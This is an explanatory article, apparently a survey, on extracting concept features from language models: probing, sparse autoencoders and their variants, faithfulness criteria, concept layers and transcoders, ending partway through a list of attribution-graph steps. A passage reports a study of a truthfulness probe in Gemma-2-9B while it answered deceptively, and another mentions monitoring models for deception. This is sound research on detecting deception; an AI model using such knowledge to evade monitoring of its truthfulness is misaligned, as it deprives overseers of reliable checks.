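# Extracting concept features from neural networks: sparse autoencoders, built-in concept layers, and whether they match what the model computes

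## Activations, concepts and what it means for a feature to be faithful

Concept extraction is a branch of interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It aims to identify which human-understandable concepts, such as "legal contract" or "French text", a network uses to produce a given output. In an ordinary network, engineers choose the architecture and training data but not the concepts. An optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and whatever concepts the network learns are scattered through those numbers, unlabelled.

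Researchers try to list a model's concepts in two ways. Post-hoc methods analyze a finished model without changing it. The best known trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal states as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The other approach builds a concept layer into the model and trains the two together. At this layer, the model's state consists of concept strengths. Both approaches produce a list of concepts with a number for each. Two such lists can look equally convincing but relate to what the model computed in very different ways.

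### From tokens to logits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of d numbers (several thousand in a large model). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the vector at every position. The first comes from attention, which computes weights between positions and mixes information from the heavily weighted ones into the current one. The second comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, and applies a nonlinear function to each one. The classic choice is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The MLP then multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to d numbers.

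Since each component adds to the vector and never overwrites it, the vector at layer ℓ is a running total:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention outputs of layers 1 to ℓ) + (MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of models, gives this formula, leaving aside some rescaling steps. The running total is usually called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model holds for one position at one point in its computation, either in the residual stream or at the output of a single component.

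At the top of the stack the model turns the last activation h into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each token y has its own vector W_y, and its score, the logit, is a dot product:

ℓ_y = h · W_y

A final step converts logits into probabilities. Because each logit is a dot product with h, writing h as a sum of pieces splits the logit exactly into one contribution per piece. This is important for concept layers, and it holds for any way of dividing h, sensible or arbitrary. An activation in an earlier layer generally has no such exact split, because nonlinear layers lie between it and the logits.

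### Concepts as directions

A concept is a unit of meaning that a person can recognise as present in or absent from an input. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, including those that people have no name for. If models compute largely with units that people can't name, any list of nameable ones will be incomplete, however good the method.

A feature is the proposed representation of a concept inside the network, usually a direction, given by a vector φ in activation space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the dot product φ · h measures how strongly the concept is present in activation h, and adding a multiple of φ to h pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The weak version of the hypothesis covers only some concepts, while the strong version covers all of them. Under the strong version, every activation is approximately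 a sum of features, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, with strengths α that depend on the input.

The evidence favours the weak version. In support of it, Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear classifiers on activations and of steering, which means editing an activation to push the output towards or away from a concept. They cite concepts that occupy several interacting dimensions and algorithms that depend on nonlinear steps as evidence against the strong version. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a chat model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that this direction need not be the only form in which the model represents refusal.

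### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. It would be simpler if each neuron stood for one concept, and the structure of an MLP gives a reason to hope for this, because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neurons natural axes. The residual stream has no such axes.

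The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so not every feature can have its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. If only green is present, the reading for red is −½, which ReLU turns into zero, correctly indicating that red is absent. If red and green are both present, the reading for red is 1 − ½ = ½, half its true strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every colour reads zero.

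A network can store more features than it has dimensions as long as few of them are active together, and small networks do learn to do this in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a network had to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored more than two when the features were rarely active, and the ReLU filtered some of the resulting interference.

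Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when neurons outnumber features, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Still, the hypothesis is the main reason to look for directions instead of neurons, and SAEs are based on it. If only a few of a very large number of features are active at any moment, a method that looks for sparse sums has a chance of finding them.

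### Decodable information and used information

To test whether a model represents some property, a researcher can train a probe, which is a simple, usually linear classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations. High accuracy from a linear probe shows that the activations contain the information and that a linear rule can extract it. Failure is weaker evidence because, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses, information can be present without being linearly decodable, and nonlinear probes have recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones. Neither success nor failure shows whether the model uses the information.

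*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from BERT, a language model that predicts words from context. A linear probe on BERT's last activations identified where phrases begin with 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then removed this information by training a probe, deleting the directions it relied on, and repeating with a fresh probe until no linear probe beat guessing by more than one percentage point. This required deleting 36 directions, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, going from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Removing information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) cut that accuracy to 61.9 per cent, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at 89.7 per cent.

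In those runs BERT could see the word it had to predict, but hiding the word changed little. With the word hidden, removing information about phrase beginnings lowered the score by less than one point. The result also applies to only one place in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and merely carry them along afterwards.

The repetition in their procedure is important because deleting a direction can leave the information in place. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), deleting the directions that seemed to encode a text's language could make a probe trained beforehand fail, but a probe retrained afterwards still identified the language more than 99.7 per cent of the time. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a case in which deleting a probe's direction affected behaviour but left the property readable. Finding no effect after a single deletion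 is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores a property.

A network can carry information it does not use because that information is left over from earlier training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense about 80 per cent of the time. Much of this came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started from random vectors instead, the probes scored between 60 and 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

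A model can also use information that is hard to decode with a probe. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) took an image model trained to count objects and copied activations from its run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, swapping the activation at an object's location changed the model's answer, although a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, a probe read the count with over 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping activations did not change the answer.

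The gap between decoding and control depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that two Llama models scored fairly well both on decoding a thing's category and on changing the model's words through the decoded directions, while Qwen3 14B often allowed reasonable decoding but little control.

SAE features have the same problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked the SAE features by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Deleting the shared features flipped 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending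 on how many were deleted. Deleting probe-only features flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap was smaller, at 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only features, so the probe-only features clearly had an effect too. The experiment does show that alignment with a good probe is a poor guide to which features drive the output.

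### Two yardsticks

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the computation that produced the output. The probing results show why accuracy alone cannot establish faithfulness, and researchers have recently proposed two stricter standards.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and separated four claims that a researcher might make about a set of features. One is recoverability, the claim that a method finds the structure that is there. Researchers can check this directly only on synthetic data, where they know the answer, and even there the result can depend heavily on the setup. In one test with 128 known features, a common type of SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of them when 20 features were active per input, but only 23.4 per cent when 50 were. Linearity and superposition also don't guarantee that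 there is a single dictionary to recover. Another claim is semantic interpretability, which means that a feature's description is right. A few inputs that fit the description are weak evidence for this. It is stronger evidence if the description correctly predicts whether the feature will be active on new inputs, including some chosen because they almost fit the description.

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it picks out computations the original model uses. Behavioural utility is success on a task, such as classifying text or changing a model's style. It requires the least agreement with the model's computations, since a classifier can do well with features that the model never uses.

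The natural way to test mechanistic faithfulness is to change an internal variable and observe the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues, building on earlier work by Makelov and others, give an example in which a successful intervention is misleading. An activation has three coordinates, and the output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so the third accounts for the entire difference in output.

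One direction points equally along the first two coordinates. If we copy A's component along it into B, B becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, the same as A's. The direction separates the inputs and controls the output, yet it has no component along the third coordinate. Deletion also wrongly suggests that the model uses the direction, since removing it from A leaves (1, −1, 1), whose output is 0. The edit has opened a route that the model never used. The opposite error also occurs, because a model with two redundant routes can lose a feature it uses and still give the same answer.

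The second yardstick comes from Guide Labs, the developer of Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, set five conditions on an explanation that assigns contributions to concepts:

1. Nativeness: the concept variables are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the contributions predict, before anyone runs the test, how far the logit will move under an intervention, to within a stated tolerance.
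3. Validity: the interventions are of a kind for which training prepared the model. Otherwise the test measures how the model reacts to states it has never met.
4. Interpretation: the human description of each variable accurately says what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the concepts account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation openly reports the remainder, the part they do not account for.

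The first three concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. A feature can be faithful in one of these senses but not the other. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender, a fault known as leakage. Its contribution to the logit may be exactly right even though its label is incomplete.

This list is useful, but it comes from one side of the dispute. The definition requires that these properties come from the model's training or fine-tuning, so an SAE fitted to a finished, unaltered model cannot qualify, however well it performs when measured. Madsen and colleagues also conclude that SAEs fail on agreement because nothing in the method guarantees it, but particular features could still pass when tested. The five conditions are a fair test for either family if they are applied to each feature separately and the training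 requirement is dropped.

The conditions cover only the path from concept variables to output, not how the model arrived at the concept strengths. Madsen and colleagues say that they do not claim the whole model is understandable. The conditions also do not test whether another, equally good set of concepts would give a different account, or how much the concept layer reduces performance. The validity condition needs to be read strictly. A rule that only keeps edits within the observed range would allow the misleading edit in the three-coordinate example, because the copied component has a strength that occurs naturally in A.

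Another omission is any limit on how much a person can take in. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make such a limit one of their three premises for interpretability, arguing that nobody can follow a rule with a thousand conditions. Setting aside the concepts Steerling-8B learned without labels, they found that its next-token predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of its roughly 33,000 labelled concepts. This is good evidence that the labelled concepts matter to the output, but 500 concepts are far more than anyone could inspect for each token, and cutting the number to 16 damaged the predictions.

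### The methods on two axes

The methods differ in whether people supply the concepts in advance (supervised) or the method finds them (unsupervised), and in whether they are applied after the network is trained or as part of its training.

| | Post-hoc | Trained in |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | A linear probe for phrase beginnings in BERT | The labelled concepts in Steerling-8B's concept layer |
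| Unsupervised | An SAE fitted to the activations of a finished model | A model trained so that few of its own neurons can be active at once |

Real systems can fit more than one of these categories. Steerling-8B has labelled concepts as well as about 101,000 discovered concepts, which it learned without annotations, and people usually name SAE features after training. The choice of method still involves tradeoffs. Supervision sets a concept's intended meaning in advance but finds only concepts that someone thought to specify. Post-hoc methods work on existing models, whereas a method built into training can shape the computation it is meant to explain.

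Several questions divide the advocates of SAEs from those of concept layers. Does an exact breakdown of a logit into concept contributions show how the model computed it? Do learned features do better than a null baseline that replaces the learned part with something random? Does a model have one correct set of features, or will a second run of the same method find a different, equally good set? Does a label describe everything its feature encodes, and does changing the feature change the output as predicted? How much performance does a model lose by using a concept layer, and how much of the model does each method leave in the remainder?

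## The case for recovering features after training with sparse autoencoders

Under superposition, many different combinations of features could add up to the same activation. If features are sparse, meaning that only a few can be active at once, most of these combinations are ruled out. A sparse autoencoder can search for the remaining ones with little compute.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

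An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes an activation h and calculates a strength α for each of its m features, where m is usually many times larger than the number of dimensions in h:

α_i = ReLU(e_i · h + c_i)

The vector e_i and the number c_i, both learned, determine when feature i counts as present. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either absent or present with a positive strength. The second layer, the decoder, adds up the active features:

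ĥ = b + α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α_mφ_m

Each φ_i is a learned direction, and the set of these directions is the dictionary. The vector b is a learned constant. The sum ĥ is the reconstruction, and h − ĥ is the remainder.

To train an SAE, researchers run the finished model over a large body of text, collect its activations at one layer, and adjust the SAE's numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

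‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(α₁‖φ₁‖ + α₂‖φ₂‖ + … + α_m‖φ_m‖)

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on one of Anthropic's commercial models. The first term, the squared length of the remainder, rewards accurate reconstruction. The second term, called the L1 penalty, rewards explanations that use few features at low strengths, and λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. Without the penalty, an SAE with this many features could reconstruct every activation perfectly using meaningless directions. The loss doesn't measure whether the directions are meaningful or what the model does with the activation afterwards. Researchers hope that sparse directions will be meaningful, but they have to check this separately.

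A small example shows each step. Take the activation h = (3, 1), set b to zero, and use a dictionary of three directions, each of length 1:

- φ₁ = (0.6, 0.8), with e₁ = (0, 1.25) and c₁ = 0. The reading is 1.25, so α₁ = 1.25.
- φ₂ = (1, 0), with e₂ = (1, −0.75) and c₂ = −0.25. The reading is 3 − 0.75 − 0.25, so α₂ = 2.
- φ₃ = (−1, 0), with e₃ = (−1, 0) and c₃ = 0. The reading is −3, so α₃ = 0.

The decoder computes 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (0.75, 1) + (2, 0) = (2.75, 1). The remainder is (0.25, 0). With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.0625 for the remainder plus 0.5 × 3.25 for the strengths, or 1.6875.

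The remainder here comes entirely from c₂. If c₂ were zero, α₂ would be 2.25 and the reconstruction would be exact. But the strengths would then add up to 3.5, raising the loss to 1.75. The L1 penalty therefore gives the less accurate answer the lower loss, even though both answers use the same two features. This fault is called shrinkage.

### Other ways to enforce sparsity

Ideally, the penalty would depend only on how many features are active. But that count changes in whole steps, so it has no slope for training to follow. The L1 penalty is a substitute that does have one. Besides causing shrinkage, a penalty that simply summed the strengths could also be lowered without making the features any sparser. An SAE could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Early SAEs prevented this by fixing each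 direction's length at 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each strength by the length of its direction, as in the formula above.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, addressed shrinkage with a different activation function, JumpReLU. An absent feature often gives a small positive reading. An SAE with an ordinary ReLU can screen out these false readings only by lowering c_i, which reduces genuine readings by the same amount. JumpReLU instead gives each feature a learned threshold, setting readings below it to zero and leaving those above it unchanged. In the example, setting c₂ to zero and giving the second feature a threshold of 0.25 would make α₂ equal to 2.25 and leave no remainder, while still screening out readings below 0.25.

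JumpReLU SAEs penalise the number of active features directly, and this count gives training no useful slope to follow. Moving a threshold slightly makes no difference to the loss on most activations, but it changes the average loss over many activations because a few readings always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from readings in a narrow window around the threshold. Training raises the threshold and drops these readings if they improve the reconstruction by less than λ, and lowers the threshold if they improve it by more.

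TopK SAEs drop the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set all but the k largest readings for each activation to zero and trained mainly on reconstruction. This avoids shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active features directly, instead of tuning λ by trial and error as the other methods require. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK for the same average number of active features.

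A weakness of TopK is that it gives every token exactly k features, however much or little information the token's activation holds. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) shares the allowance across a batch. For n activations it keeps the n × k largest readings, so some activations can use more than k features and others fewer. In one trained SAE, the number ranged from 1 to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule so that a token's features don't depend on the other tokens in its batch. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models tested. On Gemma 2 2B, it also left a smaller remainder than JumpReLU at every sparsity level. But at two of the three levels its reconstructions did more damage to the model's predictions, so a smaller remainder can evidently leave out more of the information the model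 uses.

Matryoshka SAEs deal with a side effect of sparsity itself. For a comma, it is cheaper to activate one "comma" feature than both "punctuation" and "comma". As dictionaries grow, general features therefore tend to split into specific ones or develop gaps where a specific feature has absorbed some of their cases. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the features in a fixed order and added up several reconstruction errors:

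‖h − ĥ_{m₁}‖² + ‖h − ĥ_{m₂}‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ_m‖²

Here ĥ_{m₁} uses only the first m₁ features, ĥ_{m₂} uses the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. The earliest features have to reconstruct activations without the later ones, so they tend to stay general, but the design leaves a slightly larger remainder. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, this design greatly reduced but did not eliminate splitting and absorption, and came first or close to first on several practical tasks.

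### From sparse coding to commercial models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that recovering features from a trained network is equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field described in 1997. By the early 2010s, researchers were training sparse autoencoders on images and finding features such as edges. In 2021, Yun and others applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model.

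Interest in sparse autoencoders grew quickly after two papers in autumn 2023, one by Cunningham and colleagues and the other, *Towards Monosemanticity*, from Anthropic (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The Anthropic team had first tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active. The neurons still responded to unrelated things, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token from four equally common features, each of which calls for a different token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours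 the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. The team concluded that sparsity during training would not produce fully readable language models and turned to dictionaries learned after training. The argument applies to sparsity alone, and we can infer little from it about models that also train on concept labels.

Researchers fitted SAEs to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. One feature responded to Arabic script in a way that no single neuron did. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

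Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a large model by training three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The features included one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which also responded to pictures of the bridge even though the SAE had been trained only on text. However, about 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they did not activate once in 10 million tokens.

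A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. They initialized each feature's encoder vector to its dictionary direction and added a small loss term that trained dead features to predict the reconstruction error. With these changes, only 7 per cent of the features were dead.

OpenAI also released a full set of SAEs for the small open model GPT-2, and *Llama Scope* (2024) provided TopK dictionaries with millions of features for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Dictionaries for open models have been more useful to outside researchers, who cannot collect activations from closed models. In 2024, Goodfire launched a chat interface that let people inspect and adjust SAE features in Llama-3-8B, but by February 2026 it had withdrawn both the demo and the API.

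SAEs now have varied uses. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers work from 2025 and 2026 in which SAEs detect answers that a retrieved document does not support, help choose data for fine-tuning, and show how a model has changed after an update. One study removes features that identify the language from text embeddings, so that a search in one language finds documents in another. Another study uses the same kind of feature to make a model reply in a chosen language.

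### How features get names and scores

A newly trained SAE provides a numbered list of directions with no descriptions. The list is far too long for people to go through, so researchers have a language model write the descriptions and then test them, a procedure called automated interpretability.

Labeling a feature begins with collecting text passages in which it is active. Many neurons seem to have a single meaning when a researcher reads only the passages that activate them most, but show several meanings at lower activation strengths. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled passages from the whole range of strengths. A language model then reads the passages and describes what they have in common.

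The next step is to test the description on new text. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude only the description and had it predict how strongly the feature would respond to each token in 60 unseen passages of nine tokens each. The score was the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the true strengths. In a simpler test, now common, a language model reads the description and decides, yes or no, whether each of several passages should activate the feature. It scores a point for each correct decision.

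By these measures, SAE features were much easier to describe than neurons. Bricken and colleagues also tested whether a feature's description predicted its effect on the output. Claude used the description to judge whether the feature would make a given token more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons also found features easier to interpret. On a scale where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable, the median was 12 for features and zero for neurons. But the rater was one of the paper's authors, and the sample covered only 162 features and neurons.

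The scores depend heavily on which passages the test includes. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" fits every case where the feature is active, so it does well on a test made up mostly of those cases. It is still wrong, because it also predicts activity on every other use of the word. Harder negative examples catch this kind of error. In Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the language model had to tell one genuine passage from three that belonged to features with very similar descriptions.

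A high score does not show that the model uses the feature, and it may not even show that the SAE has learned much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.87 for SAEs with parts fixed at random values, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### What proponents claim

The most practical argument for SAEs is that they work on existing models. An SAE needs only a model's activations, so Anthropic could study the exact version of Claude 3 Sonnet that its customers were using, without having to train a different model with a concept layer.

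Proponents add that the method does not alter the model. The weights stay the same, and so do the outputs as long as the SAE only reads activations. Training the SAE can take little computation. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs, on models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The SAE for GPT-4 needed 40 billion tokens. The argument fails if the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, because the outputs then change. When Gao and colleagues did this in GPT-4, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

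Sparse autoencoders also don't require anyone to list concepts in advance. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to code with security flaws and to general discussion of such flaws, as well as features for sarcasm and flattery. Someone listing these concepts by hand would have had to think of each one and then find labelled examples of it.

None of this shows that the model itself uses the features. Bricken and colleagues offer two arguments on this point. One is based on the simplicity of the encoder. More powerful algorithms for finding sparse sums exist, but they might recover features that the model can't access. An SAE's encoder is a single matrix followed by a ReLU, much like the first half of an MLP, so the model's next layer should be able to extract anything the encoder can. This makes it plausible that the model could use a feature, but doesn't show that it does.

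Their other, stronger argument is that the SAE never has access to the rest of the model during training, so a feature's effect on the output is independent evidence. If a feature that responds to Arabic script also makes Arabic characters more likely, the training procedure cannot have produced the match. Bricken and colleagues found such matches repeatedly, but in a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the logits is close to linear and easy to calculate. Templeton and colleagues also changed Claude's behaviour through individual features, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to tell whether their features capture the model's computations.

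### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

By 2025 SAEs had done badly in several large tests, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced that it would give them lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these tests measured the wrong thing. They think SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on a concept the researcher has already specified, but are very good at finding concepts that nobody specified.

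The negative results fit this description. Kantamneni and others assembled 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the original activations of Gemma-2-9B, even when data were scarce or the labels contained errors. Wu and others tested detection of 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model. Prompting also beat SAEs at steering. Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to the information an SAE loses when it rewrites an activation. Someone who has labelled examples of a concept can avoid that loss by training a classifier on the original activation.

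The position paper's main positive example is a study by Movva and others of what makes people engage with news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, the vectors a language model produces to represent whole texts. They then selected the features that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. The evidence is good, though not independent, since Rajiv Movva is also one of the position paper's two lead authors.

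In this kind of work, the SAE does not need to be faithful to anything. Once researchers have a hypothesis, they can label the headlines for the concept directly and check whether it predicts engagement, without using the SAE again. A bad feature wastes some effort but does not lead to a false conclusion. For the same reason, researchers learn about headlines and readers when a hypothesis succeeds, but they get no evidence that the embedding model uses the concept in any computation.

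The same applies to Tjuatja and Neubig's *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. Its SAE has 3,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, and takes as input an embedding of the text and the probabilities the models assigned to it. The method scales up the probabilities to make up 70 per cent of the input's magnitude, so that they influence the features. It found that OLMo2-13B handles archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would", better than the smaller OLMo2-7B. This is useful to know, but the features describe differences in the models' performance, not the inner workings of either model.

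Peng and colleagues give one example that concerns a model's computation. Lindsey and others studied a model that wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it" and then a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the second line began, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Nobody would have known to train a probe for this. But the features only suggested the explanation, and the researchers needed interventions to confirm it. They also used a variant of the SAE that learns to predict a later layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input.

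The distinction between discovery and action explains the published results fairly well, but it may not justify using SAEs for the purposes that matter most to some researchers. Someone who wants to monitor a model for deception, for example, already knows which concept to look for. Peng and colleagues accept that people who care mainly about such problems may see little reason to invest more in SAEs, although they cite newer studies in which SAEs do better on known concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a well-tuned probe on the original activations when the target is known, and using an SAE when one set of features can serve many questions or when the aim is to find something new.

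## The case for modelling the computation instead of the activations

An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct activations with little error, but a direction can make up a large share of an activation and still have little effect on the model's output. Many of the SAE's features may therefore represent patterns that the rest of the model barely uses. To address this in already trained models, some researchers keep the SAE but train it to preserve the model's output. Others imitate the components that transform activations instead of reconstructing the activations themselves.

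### Training an SAE on the output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, kept the SAE's two layers and its sparsity penalty but changed the rest of the loss. During training they put the reconstruction ĥ in place of the activation h, ran the remaining layers of the model without changing their weights, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones y:

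KL(ŷ, y) + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_m)

The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Since the remainder doesn't appear in this loss, the SAE can leave out anything that doesn't affect the output.

In the middle of GPT-2 small, an end-to-end SAE with about 28 active features per token degraded the model's predictions only as much as an ordinary SAE with about 69. The end-to-end SAE took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. It might need fewer features because it learned the ones the model uses, or because it learned a different way to produce the same output. In later layers, the activations it produced were much further from the original ones than the ordinary SAE's were, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

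Braun and colleagues therefore added a third term to the loss, the squared distance between the original and altered activations at every later layer. This version needed about 37 features and kept the later layers' activations about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE did.

### Transcoders

Even an end-to-end SAE describes the activations at only one point in the network. It doesn't show how features in one layer produce features in the next, because an MLP lies between them and a typical SAE feature is spread over many of the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A researcher can find that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one text, but this doesn't show whether it would do so on another.

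A transcoder avoids the problem by imitating the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it the same encoder and decoder as an SAE. It takes the MLP's input x and produces a sum of active features, TC(x). The difference is in the loss, which compares that sum with the MLP's output instead of with x:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_m)

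Replacing the MLPs with transcoders makes the connections between features simple. Feature i in one layer adds α_i × (φ_i · e_j) directly to the reading of feature j in a later layer, where α_i is feature i's strength, φ_i is the direction it writes, and e_j is feature j's encoder vector. The strength varies from text to text, but the dot product doesn't, because it depends only on the trained weights. If the dot product is 0.5 and feature i has strength 4, it adds 2. Contributions that travel between positions also depend on the attention weights.

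This lets researchers study a feature without looking at any text that activates it. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how much each token in the vocabulary would contribute directly to its activation. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

Transcoder features also seem about as readable as SAE features. The researchers examined 50 of each from Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

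### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to all of a model's MLPs at once. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features at every layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, using a separate direction for each layer.

Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and single-layer transcoders learn a new feature for it each time. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are designed to avoid this repetition. On a prompt about capital cities, single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only "Copenhagen" features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

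| Method | What it reads | What training makes it match |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation | The same activation |
| End-to-end SAE | An activation | The model's next-token probabilities |
| End-to-end SAE with added term | An activation | The probabilities and the activations in later layers |
| Transcoder | One MLP's input | That MLP's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | The outputs of all the MLPs |

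An attribution graph uses the CLT to explain why the model gave a particular token on a particular prompt. To build one, researchers go through these steps:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and its MLP outputs.
2. They replace each MLP output with the CLT's estimate and add back the difference between the two. This difference is the remainder, and it enters the graph as a fixed vector for each layer and position.
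3. They freeze the attention weights and scaling factors at the recorded values. The reading of each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and remainders.
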